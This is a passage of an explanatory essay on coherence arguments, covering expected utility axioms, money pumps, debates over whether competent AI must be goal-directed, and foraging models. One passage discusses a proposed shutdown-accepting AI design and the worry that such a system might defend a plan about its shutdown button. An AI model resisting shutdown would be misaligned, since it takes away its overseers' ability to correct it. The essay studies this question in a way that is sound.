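# When competent behavior implies expected-utility maximization: theorems, foraging animals, human heuristics and AI systems

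## Expected utility, coherence arguments and three claims about competent agents

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In this theory, an agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a company or a machine) gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. The rule that assigns these numbers is the agent's utility function. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results to get the option's expected utility. It then takes the option with the highest expected utility.

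Some researchers who think about advanced AI predict from this theory that a sufficiently competent system will act as if it maximizes the expected value of one utility function. They argue that any other way of choosing would expose it to needless losses. This coherence argument is one reason people have given for expecting powerful AI systems to pursue a single goal wherever they act. Part of the argument is mathematics, and the rest is a claim about what happens to agents when something makes them good at what they do. There is evidence for that claim from animals, people and AI systems.

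### A lottery in numbers

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) concerns a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. That ranking alone does not reveal how much better Bangkok is than Amsterdam. To find out, offer the traveller a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery ticket that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the traveller no longer cares which one he gets. Suppose this happens when the ticket carries a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. The ticket's expected utility is then

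1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4,

and since the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as the ticket, Bangkok's utility is also 3/4.

With that number, we can work out what the traveller should choose in cases he has not yet faced. A ticket with an even chance of Cardiff has an expected utility of 1/2, so he should turn it down and go to Bangkok, but he should give up Bangkok for a ticket with a 9/10 chance of Cardiff.

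The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, then Bangkok has utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful, so one person's utilities cannot be compared with another's without further assumptions.

Utility is also not the same as money. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a guaranteed $1 million with a 90% chance of $5 million. The gamble pays $4.5 million on average, but taking the guaranteed million is reasonable if the first million would improve your life far more than the next four.

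### The four axioms

Why should anyone weigh outcomes by probability and add them up, rather than doing something else? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 by starting from preferences instead of numbers. They imposed four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
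- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. (The formal version also covers indifference.)
- Continuity: for any three options ranked worst, middle and best, some lottery between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third thing to a gamble between B and that same third thing at the same odds.

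Continuity sounds odd when the worst option is death, because many people say that no chance of dying, however small, would be worth $10. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Independence is a different requirement from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which often comes up in work on animal choice and says that the preference between two options does not change when a third is added to the menu.

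Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks every lottery by

EU(L) = Σ pₖ · u(Oₖ),

where Oₖ is one of the lottery's possible outcomes and pₖ its probability. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. This is called a representation theorem, because it converts a pattern of preferences into a numerical form.

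All four axioms are needed. For a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity alone yield only numbers that rank the options, and averages of such numbers are meaningless. Suppose one pair of options is numbered 2 and 4, and another pair 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of all four options but gives the second pair the higher average, 5 against 3. Adding continuity and independence makes the averages meaningful.

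The theorem takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a related result in which the agent's preferences determine both its probabilities and its utilities, so the theory can cover a mountaineer judging the weather as well as a gambler holding a numbered ticket.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* stresses that the theorem's axioms constrain preferences at a single time. Someone who picks tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday may have changed his mind, and experimenters, who have to collect choices one after another, cannot always tell a change of mind from an inconsistency. The theorem also leaves open how the agent arrives at its choices. An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, but it may do so without computing anything.

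Yudkowsky illustrates this as-if maximization with Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as he can. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by buying the machine instead. Once he has no such improvements left to make, an observer can describe his spending as if he put a fixed price on a life (setting aside complications with options too large for the budget). If he accepted every option under $500,000 per life, rejected every option over $600,000, and saw none in between, any price between those two figures fits his choices. Robert may find it obscene to put a price on a life and may never have thought of a number.

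### The money pump

The representation theorem does not explain why an agent should or would obey the axioms. The usual answer is that an agent that violates them is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it started with.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap any of these options for one it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers it C for A and 1 unit, then B for C and 1 unit, then A for B and 1 unit. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers what it is offered, and it ends up with A and 7 units. If it had refused all three trades, it would still have A and 10 units. Its strategy was therefore dominated, which means that some available alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

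Cycles like this can come from ordinary tastes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate in 1955 choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate thinks the prestige of each step up in rank is worth $500, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. A dean who knows this collects $20 for each of three swaps, and the candidate ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

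An obvious objection is that an agent that foresees the whole scheme would avoid it, and this is true of the pump just described. While holding C, the agent can foresee that if it accepts B, it will then pay to get A back, ending up with A and 3 units less than it started with. It prefers to keep C, so it stops after one trade, having paid 1 unit for something it prefers to A.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The agent starts with A, and the trader first offers to let it pay a small sum to keep A and end the dealing there. If it declines, it can take B and stop. If it declines that too, it can take C or keep A for free. The agent reasons backwards from the last step, where it would take C over A. One step earlier, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first step it must either pay a little to keep A or end up with B, and since it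 prefers A to B even after the payment, it pays. It has paid for something it could have kept for free by declining every offer, even though it knew what offers were coming.

The independence axiom has its own money pump, built on a pattern of choice that the French economist Maurice Allais described in the early 1950s. In Yudkowsky's simplified version, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first requires u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million). The second requires 0.5 × u($1 million) < 0.45 × u($5 million), which simplifies to u($1 million) < 0.9 × u($5 million) and contradicts the first.

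To turn this into a loss, suppose a coin toss decides whether the person gets nothing or plays one of the first pair of gambles, and a switch selects which one. Before the toss, the person faces a choice between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin comes up favourably, the alternative is now a certain $1 million, and the person pays a second penny to set the switch back.

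Gustafsson holds that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Not everyone agrees. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), for example, argues that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable.

### From avoiding losses to maximizing utility

Yudkowsky's essay gives the best-known version of the coherence argument for AI. With its steps laid out, it runs roughly as follows:

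1. If no combination of probabilities and utilities can represent an agent's choices, the agent will in some situations follow a dominated strategy.
2. Whatever process makes an agent highly competent will also tend to remove its dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of a highly competent agent will look like expected-utility maximization.

The first premise is the one the pumps support. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his examples are not proofs, and he refers readers to a family of formal results for those. Whether those results establish the premise is disputed.

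Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives the fullest defence of the second premise. It describes an agent that pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 more to San Jose, and $50 to return to Berkeley, because it always prefers the next city to the one it is in. The agent can notice that it has lost $150 without knowing any decision theory. It might then change its own habits, or its programmers might fix the problem to avoid paying for more taxis. A training process that rewards good results would also tend to weaken the behaviour, as would natural selection. Each of these corrections can happen because of the losses alone, without aiming at consistency as such.

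This version of the argument covers only inconsistencies that are easy to find and seriously harm the agent's performance, because perfect consistency would take far more computation than any real agent has. It concludes only that people should not expect to be able to predict any large inconsistency in a highly optimized agent. Such an agent could still have inconsistencies that are harmless or that its particular optimizing process missed.

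AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Katja Grace, defends a still weaker claim. It argues that the possibility of loss puts some pressure on an agent to become more coherent, but that this pressure may often be too weak to matter. The pressure can change an agent from within only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, faces a realistic chance of loss large enough to bother with, responds to that prospect by becoming more consistent, and can alter its own preferences. This weaker claim is more useful because researchers can look for each condition in an actual animal or machine.

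### Three things the conclusion can mean

The sentence "competent agents maximize expected utility" can express at least three claims, and people on both sides of the debate switch between them without saying so.

1. The fit claim: some utility function fits the agent's choices.
2. The prediction claim: a simple, stable utility function predicts the agent's new choices within a domain, such as feeding or trading.
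3. The global claim: one utility function governs the agent's behaviour across all the domains in which it acts.

The fit claim is very weak unless somebody fixes in advance what counts as an outcome. One could say that the agent that paid 3 units to go round in a circle values "A after three trades" more than "A after no trades", which removes the inconsistency. As AI Impacts notes, any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence, because some utility function ranks that exact history above all others. Gustafsson blocks this move by treating two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. Experimenters do something similar when they decide beforehand to count a pellet as the same outcome whichever other foods were on offer. Once outcomes are fixed, the fit claim can fail, and there are formal tests for it, such as GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed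 preference, which checks whether choices under budgets fit some utility function.

Passing such a test still reveals little about the agent's objective. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes measures of consistency for language models that equal zero whenever some objective could explain the model's behaviour. The paper explicitly cautions that coherence does not restrict which objective that is. A model that consistently pursued the wrong objective would therefore also get a perfect score of zero.

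The prediction claim is stronger. A utility function complicated enough to fit every past choice may be useless for predicting the next one, so the test is to choose the function first and then check whether it predicts new choices.

The language of the coherence literature tends to suggest the global claim. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* refers to a "consistent global preference ordering" and describes agents without one as executing dominated strategies. Critics have challenged this claim. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that many scenarios of AI catastrophe assume a unified pursuit of goals that no human or other animal displays.

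An agent can satisfy the prediction claim in every domain and still fail the global one. Suppose Robert's hospital has two departments with separate budgets. Cardiology funds any treatment that costs less than $200,000 per life saved, and oncology funds anything up to $900,000. Each department is consistent, and an observer who has worked out its limit can predict its next decision. But the hospital as a whole saves fewer lives than it could. Moving $900,000 from oncology to cardiology would lose one life and save three, by funding treatments that cardiology now rejects at $300,000 per life. People inside either department won't see this loss. It becomes visible and correctable only if someone can move money between the two. So pressure towards consistency within a domain need not produce consistency across domains, and evidence of the first should not be taken as evidence of the second.

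We should therefore ask which of the three claims each body of evidence bears on, whether it comes from a theorem, a bird or a language model.

### Rationality in three senses, and why foragers are a test

"Rational" is at least as ambiguous as "maximizes". In 2006 the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three meanings that different disciplines had been using with little notice of one another. Philosophers and psychologists usually call a belief or an action rational if the agent reached it by sound reasoning. Economists call choices rational if they are consistent, whatever the agent wants and however it made them. Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximizes fitness, roughly the animal's success in passing on its genes, across the circumstances in which its ancestors evolved.

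An agent can be rational in one of Kacelnik's three senses without being rational in the others. A bird that always prefers pebbles to seeds, and seeds to nothing, is consistent but will starve. A spider can build an excellent web without reasoning about it. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik and his colleagues Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Lorena Pompilio with showing that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for an animal's behaviour to be well adapted. The coherence argument in effect derives one of Kacelnik's senses, consistency, from another, success (the agent does not lose what it could have kept). If Kacelnik and his colleagues are right, that derivation is weaker than it looks, at least for animals.

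Foraging animals are a good test case because, if competence leads to maximization, they should show it. An animal that wastes time or energy getting food has less of both for growing, escaping predators and breeding, so natural selection has been acting on foraging for hundreds of millions of years. Selection is the kind of optimizing process that the second premise requires, and the Arbital version of the argument lists evolutionary fitness among the pressures that should remove self-defeating behaviour.

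Foraging is also unusually easy to measure. A biologist can count the prey an animal takes, time how long it stays in one patch of food before leaving (its patch residence time), and work out the energy it gains. These measurements make the prediction claim testable. The researcher picks a currency, meaning the quantity that the animal supposedly maximizes, such as net energy per unit of time, then calculates the residence time that would maximize it and compares that with what the animals do. Because the researcher chooses the currency before making the comparison, the observations can contradict the model, and the published predictions include both successes and failures. The global claim is much harder to test this way, since most such studies look at little besides food.

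Selection acts on the losses that animals actually suffer, and starlings do not meet traders who know their preferences and make a new offer after every swap. If a starling's preferences contained a cycle that only such a trader could exploit, the cycle would not have harmed its ancestors, and selection would not have acted against it. This difference between a forager and the agent in the money pump is a reason not to read too much into either result.

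## What theorems prove about competent agents

The first premise of the coherence argument, its mathematical part, is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will in some situations follow a dominated strategy. Some critics point out that every agent's choices fit some utility function, so the premise rules nothing out. Others describe agents that fit no utility function and still never follow a dominated strategy. Both groups can be right because they mean different things by "preference". The first group infers preferences from behavior, while the second treats them as something the agent has before it acts.

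### Any behavior maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the first criticism in 2018. Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Suppose that, whatever happens around it, its program makes it twitch, then keep still, then twitch again. Write π for the robot's policy, the rule that gives its action for every possible history h of the world so far, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

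The robot scores 1 at each of the three steps, for a total of 3. Any other sequence of actions scores at most 2, and keeping still throughout scores only 1, so the robot maximizes U perfectly. The same method can construct a utility function that a rock or a chess champion maximizes perfectly.

The construction needs a small change if the robot's actions affect how long it lasts. Suppose the last twitch breaks the robot, while keeping still would let it run for ten more steps and collect ten more points. Keeping still then has higher utility under U. To prevent this, we can define U so that the robot gets no points at any step after it has departed from π. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) mentions a simpler construction in passing, in which the robot is indifferent between all outcomes, so anything it does maximizes utility.

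A robot that maximizes U in this sense has no reason to protect its battery so that it can twitch next week, but a robot that maximizes its number of twitches does, and it might become dangerous if it were clever enough. Both are expected-utility maximizers, so we can't tell from that label alone which kind a robot is.

This works only if utility can depend on whole histories, including the agent's own actions. If utility can depend only on the state of the world at a single moment, some behavior can't be described as maximizing it, such as paying $150 for taxi rides that end where they began. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences concern only such states, and people also care about things that these states can't capture.

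His conclusion was narrower than many readers thought. He believed people were likely to build goal-directed AI, and argued only that this does not follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. An argument for expecting such systems needs another premise, such as that training rewards machines for the outcomes they bring about. Defenders of the coherence argument reply that training does exactly this, so it would remove a preference for circular histories. That reply is plausible, but it depends on how training works rather than on the theorem.

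### Replies from Fernandez, Grace and Ngo

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's construction but thinks it misses what makes a system look goal-directed. For Fernandez, a system is goal-directed when treating it as an expected-utility maximizer is the best way to predict it. A program that predicts the twitching robot only needs to print "twitch" over and over, or something slightly longer if the pattern is complicated. A program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible twitch and picks the ones that U rewards would be longer and no more accurate. By contrast, you could predict a chess program's next move by running its code by hand, but it is far quicker to ask which move would help it win.

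This is close to the prediction claim, and it excludes the twitching robot. Shah objected that it depends too much on what the observer knows. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, but that gives them no reason to fear a takeover. Fernandez also has a version that avoids this problem by looking for the shortest program that predicts the behavior. But we need to know how a system behaves before we can say which program predicts it best, so we cannot use the test to infer that a system has a goal from the fact that it is competent.

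Grace makes two other replies. The first is that probability is what matters, and Shah's argument is only about logical possibility. Even if coherence rules out no behavior, it may make some behavior much more likely. The second is that coherence constrains behavior together with the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, so inventing a utility function for the twitching robot does not show that the robot has that utility function.

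Her example is a shopping assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. A coherent agent could do this if, for example, it liked agreeing to things. But if the machinery inside the assistant favors both gym access and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, the assistant is wasting money it would rather keep. This gives it or its designer a reason to change how it chooses.

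To show that such inner differences are real, Grace describes two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second car to drive off once its couple settles the argument.

She also guesses that such corrections will probably lead a creature with no settled price for a red ball between ten and fifteen blue balls to treat it as worth about twelve. The creature is much less likely to come to value one exact sequence of purchases, as the twitching robot's utility function would require. So becoming more coherent should usually make an agent more effective at getting something like what it already wanted. Grace does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Pressure toward coherence has evidently not made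 humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and it may not affect a system whose only "preferences" are tendencies to behave in certain ways.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied under Grace's essay that nobody has explained what these inner preferences are. Grace's criterion for one is a tendency to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes behavior. Ngo compares expected utility to the health points of a video game character. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that more is always better, and real people do have something like health, but it doesn't follow that a real body contains a quantity of health points. Another commenter answered that such a theorem would still be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed about that use, but thought health points would be a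 poor guide for anyone designing an artificial liver.

Shah and Grace disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think coherence could push an agent that already has goals in some weak sense to become more strongly goal-directed, though neither knows how strong that pressure is. Shah argued that mathematics does not show that an intelligent system must have even weak goals.

### An agent that cannot compare everything

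The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that people cite in support of the premise and argued that none of them proves it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented numerically, but they don't address losses. The Dutch book theorems show that a bookmaker can offer a losing set of bets to anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they constrain only beliefs. An agent's degrees of belief could follow those rules even if no utility function represents its preferences.

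Thornley's main target is the completeness axiom. Suppose someone has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If you add a dollar to one pot, she will prefer that one, so she was indifferent between them. Now suppose she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may still leave her with no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. She may have to pick one, but she can pick arbitrarily without thinking the two are equally good.

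She prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), and finds the album (B) comparable to neither. No utility function fits these preferences. If we gave incomparable options equal utility, we would need u(A+) = u(B) = u(A), which contradicts her preference for A+ over A.

Incomplete preferences can still have a lot of structure. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, showed that if we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utilities represents the agent instead of a single one. The agent is like a committee that prefers one option to another only when all its members do. If one member gives A+, A and B the values 6, 5 and 2, and another gives them 2, 1 and 7, they agree that A+ is better than A but disagree about whether B is better than either.

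A trader may be able to exploit an agent who prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. Suppose she starts with A+. The trader offers B for it, and she may accept. The trader then offers A for B, and she may accept again. If she accepts both trades, she ends up with A when she could have kept A+, so she has followed a dominated strategy.

Thornley answers that nothing forced her to. She can follow the rule of never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. When she accepts B, she turns down A+. Since A is worse than A+, the rule makes her refuse the second trade, and she keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred A to B.

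The rule never makes an agent choose against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose an agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent prefers Y to Z. Z must then be worse than X too, so an agent that saw this choice coming would have kept X. If an agent lacks the knowledge or ability to plan this way, its losses may come from ignorance and need not show any fault in its preferences.

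### Objections to the rule

Shah thought "there are no coherence theorems" was a misleading way to put this, and he offered a small theorem of his own. Let p(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation x to situation y, and suppose that no round trip ever extracts money from the agent. If p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both positive, then p(z, x) must be negative, because otherwise a trader could profit by moving the agent from x to y to z and back to x. The theorem derives a real conclusion about preferences from the absence of a money pump. But it rules out only cycles, and, as Shah pointed out, it assumes completeness by giving every pair of situations a price. He and Thornley ended up agreeing that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility just because it avoids dominated strategies, but they still disagreed about whether anyone had seriously claimed that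 one did.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that the rational choice at any point depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. Thornley's rule violates this assumption, because a woman who gave up A+ to get the album must refuse to swap it for A, though she could accept if the album had been a gift. Philosophers can argue about whether the past should matter in this way, but the assumption looks weak as a prediction about machines, since a machine can easily keep a list of what it has refused.

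The case for the other axioms is also weaker without completeness. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, but does not find X at least as good as Z. If its preferences are complete, it must prefer Z to X, which creates a cycle that a trader can exploit. If its preferences can be incomplete, X and Z may be incomparable, and then there is no cycle. An agent that strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a cycle whether or not its preferences are complete.

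A different objection grants that an agent with gaps can avoid losses, but says that it would do better without the gaps. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine that John and David share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it. Their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
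| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

If they have mushroom and the next offer is anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and the next offer is pepperoni, David vetoes it. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract under which John will drop his veto with some probability and David will drop his with another. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but sometimes get pepperoni when they would have had mushroom. If that happens 10% of the time, each gains 0.1 in expected utility. When both vetoes are dropped, the pair has a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has the same incentive to commit to a complete ranking, and that it will keep doing so until a utility function fits its choices.

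They list several weak points in their own argument. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan ahead when they sign the contract. John and David must also expect the same offers, or they may not find probabilities that suit both. The argument starts from an agent that refuses every swap between incomparable options, which is only one way to handle such options.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) analyzes another way for an agent with incomplete preferences to choose. The agent compares whole plans. At each step it picks any plan that its preferences allow and that no other such plan has previously beaten. Petersen proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. If it knows that it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, it will not stay with mushroom, because a plan that ends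 in pepperoni is better. It gets the benefit of the contract without deciding how anchovy compares with the other two.

In the comments under Petersen's article, John Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan at the outset and then acts as though it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. Petersen replied that following a plan does not reveal a preference for it. An agent offered A+, A and B might take B today and A+ tomorrow, which it would not do if it strictly preferred B. He compared the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

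The rule works less well when the agent faces choices it did not foresee. Suppose the agent gives up A+ for B without knowing that someone will later offer it A. When the offer comes, the rule makes it keep B, so it then behaves as if it preferred B to A. Petersen shows that this never happens if the surprise brings no new options. If there are new options, and the options fall into separate groups such that the agent can compare them only within a group, the rule still lets it choose any group's best option, however many choices it faces.

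The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to design an AI system that will let people switch it off because of gaps in its preferences. The system would have no preference about when someone presses the button, so it would have no reason to give anything up to influence the timing. Wentworth fears that the system would settle on a plan in which the button is pressed, or one in which it isn't, and then defend that plan. Petersen replies that his theorems do not cover Thornley's full design, which includes further conditions meant to prevent this.

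The philosopher Adam Bales questions how useful this protection is. A money pump can harm an agent only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the right goods. An agent with consistent preferences can still fall for a fraud or lose money to a better-informed investor, so effort spent on consistency might be more useful elsewhere. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, and companies with such boards survive in competitive markets.

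Bales adds that reforming inconsistent preferences can look bad to the agent that does it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent considers a loss because it prefers C. Bales still expects optimization to push AI systems some way towards consistency, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. A system under that pressure could fill the gaps in its preferences, or it could keep them and remember what it has refused. The theorems don't establish which is easier to build or to reach through training.

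### What the complete class theorem assumes

The result that comes closest to the first premise is the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It does connect dominated strategies with expected utility. Consider a farmer who has to decide each evening whether to cover her crop against frost. Covering it is worth 8 to her if there is a frost and 4 if there isn't. Leaving it uncovered is worth 0 in a frost and 10 otherwise. She also hears a forecast that is right three times out of four. Averaging over the forecaster's mistakes, her policies are worth:

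| Policy | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Always cover | 8 | 4 |
| Never cover | 0 | 10 |
| Follow the forecast | 6 | 8.5 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 2 | 5.5 |

Doing the opposite of the forecast is dominated, because following the forecast is better whether or not there is a frost. None of the other three policies is dominated, and each is best for some probability of frost: never covering below 20%, following the forecast between 20% and about 69%, and always covering above that.

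The theorem covers any problem with finitely many states and policies in which the agent can also randomize between policies. In such a problem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every state a positive probability. So an observer who sees the farmer follow the forecast can describe her as acting as if she believed the chance of frost was, say, 40%, even if she has never thought about it.

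The theorem gives us those probabilities, but it assumes the utilities. Each cell of the table contains a single number, which requires putting a saved crop and an evening's labor on one scale. If the farmer also cares about the birds that feed in the field but has no rate at which she would trade birds for crops, we cannot fill in the table. As Thornley points out, the theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, so it cannot show that an agent needs them to avoid dominated strategies.

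The same mathematics helps to settle the disagreement between Wentworth and Petersen. If the two columns, frost and no frost, are replaced with the two committee members who could not agree about the album, an undominated plan maximizes some weighted average of the members' utilities. An observer can therefore find a single utility function that fits any one plan the agent carries out, as Wentworth suspected. But the agent's preferences do not fix the weights in advance. If it faced the same problem again, it could choose a plan that implies quite different weights, which the first utility function would fail to predict.

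### What an agent must know to do well

Unlike these theorems, two more recent ones start from competence in the ordinary sense of doing well at many tasks. Their conclusions are about what the agent has learned. Both use regret, the gap between an agent's performance and that of the best possible policy.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved the first in 2024. They describe an environment as a network of variables that cause one another, some of which affect the agent's utility. The agent's decision affects its utility but not those other variables. The best decision must differ between some versions of the environment, since otherwise a fixed habit would be enough. An experimenter changes the environment by intervening on individual variables, or by mixing such interventions at random, and the agent learns what the change is. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's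 regret stays below a small bound δ under every such change.

They prove that, for almost all such environments, the agent's policies are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that influence its utility. If the agent is optimal (δ = 0), the model is exact. For small δ, the model's possible errors grow in proportion to δ.

Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether it will rain, and an observer wants to infer r, the probability of rain that the agent's policy reflects. The observer sets up a machine that keeps the sky dry with probability 1 − q and leaves the weather alone with probability q, and tells the agent q. The chance of rain is now q × r, so an optimal agent guesses "rain" only when this is above 1/2. If the agent switches its guess at q = 0.625, then r must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Other interventions reveal what causes what. For example,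 if someone pushes a barometer's needle down by hand, a good forecaster should not expect rain, even though low readings usually go with rain.

In 2025 Richens and Everitt, with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue goals over many steps. They assumed that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that do not change over time. The agent can observe the state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

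Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem says that an observer can extract an estimate of P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

An agent needs a more accurate model to handle longer goals. If an optimal agent can handle goals with 201 subgoals, its model's error for an event with a true probability of 1/2 is at most 0.05. If the agent falls 10% short of the best chance of success, the limit rises only to about 0.053.

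The extraction method resembles the one in the rain example. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes turns on a light. The observer offers the agent two ways to succeed: pull the lever 100 times and have the light come on at most k times, or pull it 100 times and have it come on more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these options. By raising k until the agent switches options, the observer learns roughly how often the light comes on. The theorem requires goals with several steps, because an agent that is good only at one-step goals need not have learned any of these probabilities.

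Both theorems concern what an agent knows, and in both the goal comes from outside the agent. The 2024 theorem fixes the utility as part of the task. In the 2025 theorem, someone can tell the agent to turn the light on today and keep it off tomorrow, and the agent has to be good at both. It can use the same knowledge of the lever for each goal. The theorem does not show that the agent has any goal when nobody has given it one, although one could describe it as having the single goal of doing whatever it is told. An agent could satisfy every assumption and still have no utility function that governs its behavior across tasks.

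The theorems also don't specify what form the knowledge takes. The agent might consult an explicit model, or the knowledge might be spread over thousands of separate rules that an observer could decode only by asking the right questions. The theorems apply only to agents that do well across the whole range of changes or goals. An animal that has always lived in one kind of environment can do well there with a simple rule that would fail elsewhere, and neither theorem implies that it must know why the rule works.

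## What evolutionary models say about consistent choice

In several evolutionary models, an animal that maximizes food or fitness by construction still makes choices that break the consistency axioms. Biologists have used such models to examine whether natural selection removes inconsistent choices, as we might expect if it works against wasteful foraging.

### A food-maximizing forager that chooses in a circle

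McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, modeled a forager that maximizes its long-run rate of energy gain. It can eat three types of food, each with an energy content and a handling time, during which it can't eat anything else. Each food can disappear and reappear over time, with probabilities that don't depend on what the forager eats.

Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, give a simplified version with these foods:

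| Food | Energy | Handling time | Energy per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |

A and C vanish after one unit of time whether or not the forager picks them, while B stays for good. A food that is missing at the start never appears. The forager tries to get as much energy as it can in 20 units of time, so its best plans are:

| Foods on offer | Best plan | Energy | Next best plan | Energy |
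|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B four times | 32 | A | 20 |
| B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times | 32 |
| A and C | A | 20 | C, then nothing | 18 |
| A, B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times | 32 |

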